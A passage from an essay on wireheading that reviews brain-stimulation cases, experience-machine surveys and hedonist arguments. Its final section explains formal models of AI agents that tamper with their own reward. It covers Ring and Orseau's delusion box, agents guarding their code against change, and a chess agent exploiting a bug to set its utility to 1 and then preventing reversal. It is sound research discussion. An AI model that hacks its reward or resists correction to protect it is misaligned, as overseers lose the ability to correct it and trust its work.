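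Pleasure may not have been the only cause of the woman's decline. Brain scans showed that the current increased glucose use on both sides of her brain, although the electrode was only on the right. Her inactivity and anxiety may have come partly from these wider effects, and a program that changed only one quantity might not have them. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation", the general name for treatment with implanted electrodes. That is a fair claim about what can happen, but we can't tell from one patient with chronic pain and a history of addiction how many other people would have done the same.

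### Parkinson's patients with remote controls

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, and some patients can adjust the current at home with a remote control. The electrodes usually lie in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement. These patients may be more prone to compulsion than most people, because their dopamine drugs can lead to compulsive habits such as gambling, and some patients become addicted to the drugs themselves.

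Morgan, diDonato and colleagues (2006), in *Self‐stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, reported on one patient who had learned to stimulate himself. According to Mind Hacks, he found that switching the device on and off produced a "morphine like" sensation, and he became quite fond of it. His case was much milder than that of the woman with the thalamic electrode. His pleasure also seems to have come from the switching. If so, a constant setting, however high, would not have produced it.

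Other patients found the remote control a nuisance. *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi, 2019) reports how ten men in London described living with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. All had remote controls, but some never used them, and those who had recently had surgery tended not to. One man let his wife operate his, and when she suggested turning it up, he told her he was all right. Another said he didn't bother to adjust the current for his involuntary movements, because otherwise the control "would be in my hand 24/7".

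The most informative of these men is one the researchers call Adam. His medication had already given him problems with impulse control, so he seemed a likely candidate for compulsive use. Instead, he worked out a careful method of adjusting the current as his medication took effect and wore off. He told the researchers that he was "on a more even keel", and his family felt more secure. So someone with a history of compulsive behaviour will not necessarily misuse control over his own brain stimulation.

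Sometimes a patient shows restraint partly because the clinic limits what he can change. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* describes a 66-year-old man who made only minor changes to his stimulation over eight months. He had earlier become unusually energetic and then violently angry after treatment, but his anger had subsided when his doctors moved the stimulation to a different contact on the electrode. His clinic lets most patients raise the voltage by only 0.1 to 0.2 volts a day, within a range that staff choose, so he could not have escalated quickly. *Remote Programming in Patients With Parkinson's Disease After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes five patients whose symptoms were poorly controlled because such limits kept them from raising the voltage far enough by themselves.

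A patient may also need more and more current without becoming compulsive. *“Motor” DDS* (Ciocca, Bocum and Tai, 2020) describes two men, aged 36 and 47, for whom the benefits of each new setting faded within weeks. The electrical energy the first man received on the left side of his brain rose more than elevenfold over 18 months, and the second man's rose eightfold over 12 months. Both had once been pathological gamblers, but neither sought excessive treatment, and their movement really did get worse until the clinic raised the current again. If Ruth kept raising her setting, that alone wouldn't prove she was addicted, because she might be trying to regain the effect she had at first.

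These patients show that a person can control stimulation of his own brain and use it sparingly, but they are a weak test of what Ruth would do. Their stimulation was mainly meant to ease tremor, stiffness and slowness, and a patient whose hand is steady has little reason to turn the current up. Larger studies don't fill this gap, because they count side effects. In a review of 1,398 patients that *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson’s Disease* cites, 4% became hypomanic (unusually elated and active) after stimulation. That figure doesn't measure how many would have chosen to stay that way, or what they would have given up for it.

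### When doctors set the level

Stimulation for Parkinson's can change mood abruptly if the current reaches the wrong spot. In *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, a patient was fairly calm until clinicians switched on a lower contact on the left side of his brain at 2.5 volts. He immediately felt ecstatic, paced, and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score on a mood scale, where higher means worse, fell from 43 to −4. When the clinicians restored his usual settings, he calmed down and his score rose to 46. The ecstasy ended with the stimulation, which is mildly reassuring about what an accidental hour at 100 would do to Ruth. But the test was short, and nobody offered him the control to see whether he would use it.

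People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often enjoy the hypomania that deep brain stimulation can cause. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had become hypomanic for about two days after a change in their settings. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit "too much". *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that some patients felt wonderful after the first adjustment and might then "chase" the feeling when it faded, so clinicians learned to raise the current very gradually. Wanting a good mood to last is very different from collapsing into self-stimulation, and these reports cannot show how often one leads to the other, because clinicians chose the settings.

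Researchers who treat depression disagree about whether to stimulate the reward system. The neurologist Helen Mayberg instead targets area 25, a small part of the cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. Her first patient described a sudden calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring, that vanished as soon as the current stopped. The lasting benefits came gradually and without euphoria. Mayberg told Nautilus that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients "who demand more and more current".

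The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer treats depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, where most of the electrodes were in the rats that starved. He said he had never seen hypomania in these patients, and that too much current made them feel, at worst, as if they had drunk too much coffee. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stimulating the bundle makes anyone crave more, though he was defending his own treatment. His patients may also have avoided the rats' fate because, by his account, his team, rather than the patients, turned up the current.

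Some newer stimulators, called closed-loop or adaptive, measure a signal from the brain and change the current in response, so neither the doctor nor the patient has to make each adjustment. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), eight patients spent two weeks each on adaptive and constant stimulation, and six chose to stay on adaptive. Patients reported better overall well-being with adaptive stimulation, but they knew which kind they were getting, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

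A similar device for depression would have to track mood, and somebody would have to choose its target mood. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers questioned raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One suggested that patients might mind automatic control of their mood more than automatic control of a tremor, because mood is closer to their "core sense of being". Such a device could prevent compulsive use by leaving the patient nothing to adjust, but it would also remove the choice that makes Ruth's case interesting.

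One patient did ask for a setting that made him happier. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety, whose doctors had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was "like being high on drugs". At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety roughly normal.

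The next day, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that he needed room to feel happier when good things happened. In a 2012 paper about the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and compared the stimulator to a pacemaker, which patients don't calibrate themselves. They also argued that raising one's happiness this way is not necessarily unethical, but that nobody had shown it to be worth the risks and cost. The man gave in and went home at 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

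He found the happiness at 5 volts unpleasantly strong, and Stein and Ray's rats likewise avoided the strongest currents. But after a night at the compromise setting he asked to be a little happier, and his doctor refused. He was asking for much less than a 10, and the request was understandable after years of severe anxiety. Nobody knows whether he would have stopped there if he had controlled the setting himself.

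## Surveys and arguments about choosing pleasure over everything else

Philosophers have asked since the 1970s whether a person would give up ordinary life for pleasure, and more recently they have asked students and other members of the public. The respondents have no electrodes in their brains, so their answers show less about behaviour than the patients' histories do. But unlike those histories, the answers show what people say they want before stimulation could have changed them.

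### The experience machine

In "The Experience Machine", a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a customer's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences at a time, coming out briefly to choose the next two, and while inside she would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, so they seem to have no reason to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that hedonism must be false.

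Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the tank. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that somebody who had spent years in the tank would be an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine would confine its users to a world that other people had made up. He then imagined better machines, including one that turned its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and one that produced whatever results they would have produced in the world. These still disturbed him, because they would live people's lives for them.

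Ruth's mood control differs from Nozick's machine because it supplies no false experiences. At 100 she would still know that she was an accountant, that she had quarrelled with a friend last week, and that she had moved the control herself. As long as she kept working, she would really be auditing real accounts for real clients, even if her office is virtual. So most of Nozick's case doesn't apply to her. But he later wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and this still applies, because Ruth at 100 would feel wonderful even if she learned that a friend had died and believed it.

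In another respect, wireheading offers less than Nozick's machine, which gives its user what seem to be friendships and achievements. Wireheading can provide constant bliss without either. Someone could consistently enter the machine for its variety but decline to use a mood control, and someone who hates being deceived could refuse the machine but use the control. We therefore can't treat people's answers about one as answers about the other.

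### Asking people who are already inside

Dan Weijers tested Nozick's scenario on first-year marketing and philosophy students. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read the scenario (84%) preferred reality, close to what Nozick expected. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could accept.

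Some of the rest may simply have preferred to leave things as they were. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference of this kind status quo bias. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing for it by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine. If they cared about reality, they should want to get out.

Felipe De Brigard ran the test in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their brains had been in an experience machine all along by mistake, and that they could either stay, with no memory of being told, or go back to their real lives. He told one group of 24 that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and three chose to leave. He told another group that they were millionaires in Monaco, and half of them chose to stay.

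The prison result proves little by itself, because people have good reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, since those students were turning down both reality and wealth. But leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they had ever known. Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's reversed story treats relationships differently from Nozick's, which could make status quo bias look larger than it is. He also objected that the groups were small and included only students. But when he gave a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, his result was within 12 percentage points of De Brigard's.

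Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst outside. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine.

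The story of Boris changed several things at once, so status quo bias may account for only part of that gap. In an earlier round of the same research, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought Boris should accept a place in the machine when somebody simply offered him one. When he had already spent half his life there, the figure was 75 of 124 (60%). The 12-point difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is much smaller than the gap between 16% and 48%. The wording varied a little between rounds, but people seem to have become more willing mainly because they were choosing for a stranger. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes the same pattern in earlier results, where some people who refused the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr then tested whether philosophers are immune to such biases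 and found that they gave only slightly more consistent answers than other people.

So the figure for Boris is better evidence of what somebody else might choose for Ruth, such as a manager setting the mood of a thousand copies, than of what she would choose for herself. The starting point also matters because of status quo bias. If Ruth first notices the control at 55, she has some tendency to leave it there. If an operator started a copy of her at 100, the same tendency would help keep the copy there, even if the original would never have chosen that setting herself.

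### How much reality is worth

These surveys make people choose between reality and a large amount of pleasure, so a person who chooses the machine may still care about reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested whether people do by rewriting the story so that its character, Boris, would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

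The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study severely flawed, because a hedonist would think the two lives were equally good and had no box to tick for that answer. The criticism is fair but probably doesn't explain the result. People with no preference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A better objection is that when both lives are equally pleasant, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose the real Boris's life. The 90% result therefore shows that most respondents preferred the real life, but not how strongly they preferred it.

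De Brigard's two groups give a rough idea of how strong the effect is: 87% would stay in the machine when the life outside was prison, and 50% when it was Monaco. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality if the difference in pleasure is big enough. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also reads the answers as trade-offs. If they are right, Ruth could care a good deal about her friends and her work and still use the control, because 100 is worth more to her. A control that can offer any amount of pleasure would test such attachments more than anything in ordinary life does.

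Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) offered people a hypothetical machine that would make the rest of their lives almost exclusively pleasurable, and 29% accepted. When they offered it as an escape from a future that would otherwise be almost exclusively unpleasant, 26% accepted. If people were trading pleasure against reality, many more should have accepted the second offer. Perhaps the tank and the electrodes put people off so strongly that they paid little attention to what they were escaping from.

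### A pill instead of a tank

Hindriks and Douven also tested a scenario without the tank, which is the closest these surveys come to a mind adjusting its own mood. They described an "experience pill" that people would take every day for the rest of their lives. Like the machine, it would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable, and it would do no long-term damage to their health. This time 53% said they would take it.

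The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for the rise. Pills are more familiar than tanks with electrodes, and the pill leaves people in touch with the world, since it changes how they feel about events but not what they believe has happened. On this reading, people refuse the pill because they want feelings that suit the occasion, such as grief at a funeral, and not because they want contact with reality.

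The second explanation matters more for Ruth, because her control would also leave her beliefs alone. But the experiment can't separate the two. The pill is less strange, less physically invasive and less deceptive than the machine, and any of these differences could have produced the extra 24 points. An experimenter could try to separate them with a pill described as causing pleasant delusions. If acceptance fell back to about 29%, then deception was the problem, and if it stayed near 53%, people had mostly disliked the tank.

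The 53% result shows that about half of those asked would accept a permanent and very large improvement in how they feel, but not that half would accept collapse. The description does not mention anyone giving up a job or neglecting a child, and most people probably pictured their usual lives with better feelings. "Almost exclusively pleasurable" could describe Ruth raising her resting level by 30 points, which would still leave her with good days and better ones, or Ruth fixing her mood at 100. Someone who accepted the pill expecting the first might be horrified by the second.

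The 47% who refused turned down lifelong pleasure that would not have harmed their health or cut them off from the world. Some may not have believed the promise about health, just as some of Weijers's students did not believe that the machine would work. Ruth would have similar doubts about a control labelled "mood" that she had found in her settings, and in her case they would be sensible.

### The hedonist case for raising the level

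The most developed arguments for engineered happiness do not recommend constant maximum pleasure. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, distinguishes uniform bliss from what he calls gradients of well-being, in which some moments are better than others but even the worst feels good.

*Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay that sets out this position, argues that lifelong happiness has a bad reputation because of soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the rat at its lever. Both images suggest that a happy creature must be stupid or idle. The essay argues that anger, fear and sadness were useful to our ancestors because they carried information, and that shifts between higher and lower states of well-being could carry the same information. A person who felt merely content in a burning building and delighted outside it would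 still have a reason to leave. Similarly, Ruth still notices her quarrel after she has raised her resting level of well-being.

The essay adds that drugs which act on dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, so more pleasure need not mean less activity. It is less convincing about the dangers. It shares Heath's poorly supported claim that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. It also claims that directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring. If that is true, boredom would not have brought Ruth back down from 100.

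Pearce's plan also depends on who controls the level. He would like to build a higher set point into people's genes, where they couldn't easily raise it further whenever they felt bad. Ruth can change her resting level at any time, on a scale that ends at 100. If she raised it to 85, an audit worth 10 points would take her to 95. Anything worth 15 points or more would take her to 100, so she could no longer feel the difference between a good result and a marvellous one. Each further increase would leave less room for differences, until she felt only uniform bliss.

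Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who studies the varieties of conscious experience, makes a different proposal in *Wireheading Done Right*. He sorts pleasure into three kinds. Fast euphoria is the excitement of stimulants, exercise or anticipation. Slow euphoria is the calm that comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs, and involves how a person sees life as a whole.

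Gómez Emilsson is one of the people most in favour of wireheading, but he thinks that the obvious ways to do it go wrong. With drugs, each dose works less well than the one before, and withdrawal brings the opposite of the feeling the user wanted. An electrode seems to avoid both problems, but some people who have one are tempted to neglect everything else. Even perfecting one kind of pleasure would cause trouble, because fast euphoria strengthens whatever a person is doing at the time. People on methamphetamine, for example, may repeat a single task for tens of hours. Euphoria also fixes their attention on the present, so somebody who normally saves for retirement may, while high, be unable to think of herself as having a future beyond the next few hours. Gómez Emilsson expects that a whole generation will probably be "lost" to such methods.

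His solution is to make each kind of pleasure wear off as a person feels it and make the next kind easier to reach, so that a mind has to keep moving between states to keep feeling good. He describes an imaginary couple, Link and Leona, who wake up eager and work hard, become creative and contemplative in the afternoon, and sink into deep relaxation at night, which restores their capacity for excitement the next morning. They always feel good but never want to stay in the same state, and they keep learning.

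Nobody has built a mind like this, and most of the evidence in the essay concerns ordinary moods. Gómez Emilsson studied hundreds of thousands of people who recorded their feelings on a social network by choosing from 176 words. People who felt "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods for an unusually long time. This suggests that the pull back towards a person's usual mood is weaker in some states than in others, but it does not show that anyone could engineer a stable cycle of euphoria.

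The proposal also gives Link and Leona little reason to care how their work turns out, because their excitement fades in the afternoon whether the morning went well or badly. If Ruth's mood followed such a timetable, she would have the energy to audit but might feel just as good about a careless audit as a careful one. Gómez Emilsson wants his wireheads to keep an accurate picture of the world, but they could know about a mistake without minding it. Pearce's gradients handle this better because they leave mood tied to events. A mind that could edit the cycle could also delete the part that makes a pleasure fade, probably while it was enjoying that pleasure most.

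### Caring about things outside one's own mind

Both proposals assume that if the feelings are right, the rest can be arranged around them. Many people don't think about their own lives this way. Nozick asks us to imagine a man who is proud of his art and happy in his family, and who never finds out that the critics laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would wish this life on a child, however pleasant it felt. The man wants his family to love him, not just to take pleasure in their love, and his pleasure depends on his belief that they do love him.

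A mood edit can take away something a mind values even if it deceives no one. *Wirehead Hedonism* describes a hoped-for future in which happy people are also kind and clever. Suppose instead that Ruth, at 100, knows that her friend is lonely but no longer feels any need to call him. She has no false beliefs, and she feels better than she ever has. But at 55 she wanted her friend to have company, and her happiness doesn't give him any. Tomasik's parent, who cares about her children's happiness as well as her own, would refuse the control for this reason.

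One hedonist reply, from Matthew Silverstein, is that people want things such as friendship and truth only because pleasure shaped their desires. Even the refusal to enter the machine may come from wanting to avoid the distress of plugging in. This is plausible for some people, just as some avoid a dentist who would spare them worse pain later. But to explain all of the 84% who refuse Nozick's offer this way, hedonists have to suppose that these people unconsciously desire pleasure when they say they want something else. Sharon Hewitt argues more modestly that we can't see where our own reactions come from, so a strong feeling that reality matters may not be evidence that it does.

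Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that people confuse what is good for a person with what is morally good. A novelist in the real world, unlike one in a tank, gives other people something to read, so we may admire the first life more even if it is no better for the person living it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* extends the hedonist view to a pill that changes what a man called Arneson cares about. He would have accurate beliefs and real relationships, and would be more satisfied by every general measure, including how far he got what he wanted. If his subjective well-being is all that matters, he should take the pill, even though he would no longer care about many of the things he cared about before.

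These replies may succeed as a defence of hedonism, but they do little to show that minds would collapse. Even if pleasure is the only thing good for Ruth, what she does with the control depends on her motives. She may still care about her friend and leave the control at 55, which a hedonist would call a mistake. Psychological replies like Silverstein's come closest to predicting her behaviour, but they are also the hardest to reconcile with what people say. The Arneson case is still a warning, because a mind's attachments give it little protection if the edit can change them too. He will presumably be glad he took the pill, but approval that comes after an edit is a poor reason to make it.

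### What people say and what they would do

Most people refuse to spend their lives in the tank, and about half (53%) would take a safe pill that made nearly all of life pleasant. A smaller change should be easier to accept, though that figure is not direct evidence for this. Nozick did not object to pleasures from the machine "in limited doses" and was asking only about a whole life inside it. *Wirehead Hedonism* quotes the Dalai Lama as saying in 2005 that he would be the first patient for an electrode that removed negative emotions, if it was riskless and left his intelligence and critical mind unimpaired. If most emulated people felt the same, many would turn their mood up a little and few would knowingly choose to do nothing but feel good.

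The surveys could be wrong about this in either direction. Respondents are told to ignore their families and other responsibilities, which are among the main things that would hold Ruth back. Some of those who refused Nozick's machine still said that a girlfriend would be sad or that they had children to look after, so people may be less willing to plug in than their answers suggest. But others refused because they doubted that the machine would work, and a mind that had watched other minds use a mood control safely would lose that doubt.

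Smith objected that nobody who answers these questions ever faces the real choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because people think more clearly about what is valuable when the machine isn't in front of them. That is reasonable if we want to know what makes a life good, but it makes the answers less useful for predicting what minds would do, because Ruth would have the control in front of her every day.

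A survey also records only one answer, while a mind with permanent access to the control would have to keep refusing, even on its worst days. Suppose that Ruth would refuse on 99 days out of 100, and that each day's decision was independent of the others. Her chance of getting through a year without trying the control would be 0.99^365, or under 3%. Real decisions are not independent, and somebody with a settled reason to refuse might do so every day for a century. But a questionnaire filled in at the start of a lecture does not measure whether a refusal would last.

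The original answer may count for even less after a first trial. People who refuse the machine have never felt the pleasure they are judging, and it has not yet affected the values they use to judge it. The woman with the thalamic electrode could not have written anything on a form beforehand that would have warned her doctors about what followed. If surveyed on the evening he settled for 3 volts, the German patient might well have said that it was enough, but by the next day he was asking for more.

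## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own reward

Rats and patients learned what brain stimulation was like by feeling it, while survey respondents had to imagine it. An agent in a formal model can calculate the consequences of changing its reward before making the change. Formal models also leave out temptation and habit, so they are a good test of whether foresight alone would keep a mind from wireheading itself. Their results are exact but apply only to agents that satisfy the models' assumptions.

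### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave their imaginary agents a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and can be programmed by the agent to replace any observation with another. Each action has two parts: one acts on the world and the other programs the box. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. An agent with the task of sorting parcels could leave it that way and sort them, or it could program the box to show it a room full of sorted parcels.

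The agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected total utility. No real computer could run one, but they are useful to study because they never miss a good strategy. If they use the box, they do so because of their goals, not because they reason poorly. Ring and Orseau compared four of them, which differ mainly in what counts as utility.

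One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward, a number from 0 to 1, arrives as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It only has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having a box, and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

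*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. A higher reward for work can delay the switch but not prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box is there.

Two of the other agents also use the box. A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and gets more the sooner this happens. If the box can produce those observations sooner than the agent can reach the goal, the agent uses the box. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations monotonous.

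The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It can learn very little from observations it has written itself, so it does not keep using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that this design may be the best one for a general AI. The design is less helpful as a model of Ruth, since hardly anyone wants only to learn. Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

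The reinforcement-learning agent resembles Ruth more closely. It has to overwrite only its reward, so it still sees the rest of the world accurately and can keep planning, just as Ruth at 100 could still read a balance sheet. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the world accurately.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agents' code, so an agent can in effect die. In the simple case they analyse, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its original code and shows itself a reward of 1 at every step, or turns into a "simpleton" that always gets 0. To maximise reward it must keep its code intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It has collapsed into self-stimulation, though it may still do a great deal to remove threats to its code.

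### Reasons to keep a goal

The delusion box changes what an agent observes but not its goal. An agent that can edit itself could also change the goal. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to protect their utility functions, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. For example, if Ruth wants her lonely friend to have company, she has a reason to make sure she still wants this next month, because otherwise she may not call him.

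Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity and considers it in one sense more fundamental than self-preservation. If a program can copy itself, it need not matter which copy survives, as long as some copy still has the goal. The argument covers only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Any sensible agent will drop a subgoal when it finds a better way to achieve its final goals.

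Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. If others can inspect its goals, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trust it. It might adopt goals that other people would prefer it to have. It might already want to become a different sort of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely to be useful enough to justify the resources needed to store it.

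None of these is a reason for Ruth to fix her mood at 100, but some could lead her to edit her motivation in other ways. If clients preferred accountants who could prove that they loved accounting, she might make herself love it, and prove it, to keep her job. She might also guard her values less carefully than an agent with an explicit utility function would. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are, and an emulation could inherit this tendency.

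### Three ways to judge an edit

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate their plans in a particular way. In their model, every action includes choosing the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent starts with *u*₁, and its first action picks *u*₂. Each utility function gives a score from 0 to 1 to *h*ₖ, everything that has happened up to the end of step *k*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

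The paper compares three formulas that an agent could use to value a plan:

- Hedonistic: *E*ₚ[*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …]
- Ignorant: *E*ₚ[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]
- Realistic: *E*ₐ[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

Here *E*ₚ is the expected total if the agent's present plan keeps choosing its actions, and *E*ₐ is the expected total if its actions come from whatever plan it has by then. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Realistic and ignorant agents both use their present utility function, but a realistic agent takes into account that an edit will change its later actions, while an ignorant agent expects to act as it would have without the edit.

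Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each. A hedonistic agent maximizes its total utility by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they edit the agent, so it may edit itself or not. If a realistic agent starts with the best plan by *u*₁, every plan it later adopts will also choose the best actions by *u*₁. It may still edit itself, for example to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at achieving its original goal.

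A small example shows how much the agent's choice depends on the formula. Suppose an agent will run for ten steps, with no discounting. It can work and earn 0.6 a step, or it can edit its utility function to report 1 a step. After the edit it will stop working, and a step without work is worth 0 by its original utility function.

| How the agent judges | Value of editing | Value of working | What it does |
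|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0 | 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts the 1 that it will report at every step. The realistic agent predicts that its edited self will stop working, so it values the edit at 0. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep working after the edit, so it counts 6 whether or not it edits itself. If it does edit itself, it will get 0 by its original values. An agent that runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9 gets the same totals as one limited to ten steps.

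Even a hedonistic agent would sometimes refuse to edit its own reward. If its owners would switch it off five steps after it stopped working, editing would be worth 5 and working would be worth 6. Such an agent might work just enough to pay for its hardware and enjoy its edited score the rest of the time. An emulation on the low wages that Hanson expects might have to do the same.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic agent would enter the command and then only have to make sure nobody reversed it. A realistic agent would not enter it, because its future self would no longer try to win.

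The model lets the agent make any edit at any time. A real mind with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong, so this assumption makes the theorem about realistic agents more reassuring. The theorem is less reassuring in other respects, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do, and that neither its utility functions nor its beliefs about how the world will respond depend on the edits themselves. But Ruth's friends and clients would notice if she became blissful, and might treat her differently. An edit made to win somebody's trust, like those Bostrom describes, works only because other people respond to it.

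### Caring about the world instead of the signal

A realistic agent protects whatever goal it has, so its goal needs to be about the right thing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should use its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, then calculate its utility from the state of the world according to that model instead of scoring its observations. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs and not about his view of them, so a delusion box that showed him happy dogs would be no use to him.

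Hibbard shows how this works in two small artificial worlds. In one, the agent observes a switch that is either on or off. After each random reset, the switch holds its value for four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can also set its observation of the switch to either value. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth, which gives an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides them, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves them unaltered.

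The agent has to discover that the switch and its observation of the switch are different things. During a training period, it overrides the observation for a step or two. When it stops, the old value comes back, so something outside its observations must have stored that value. The agent learns that the delusion box is a delusion by trying it. This is harmless for Hibbard's agent, which can't get hooked because it is pursuing a separate training goal at the time. Ruth could not safely investigate her mood control in the same way, because using it might change what she wanted to do next.

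The switch example works because the agent needs new observations. Hibbard points out that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would lose nothing by ignoring its senses. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. If the agent's utility is 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise, it has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. If it finds nothing, it fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard gives two examples of agents that avoid deluding themselves, but he does not prove that all agents of this type do.

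Hibbard does prove that an agent which changes itself only for a strict improvement will never choose to change its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened this result for realistic agents by dropping the strict-improvement condition. But the condition is still useful because, as they point out, Hibbard's result also covers ignorant agents. The ignorant agent in the ten-step example sees a tie at 6, so leaving itself alone when it has nothing to gain would protect it. People's bias towards the status quo might give Ruth some of the same protection.

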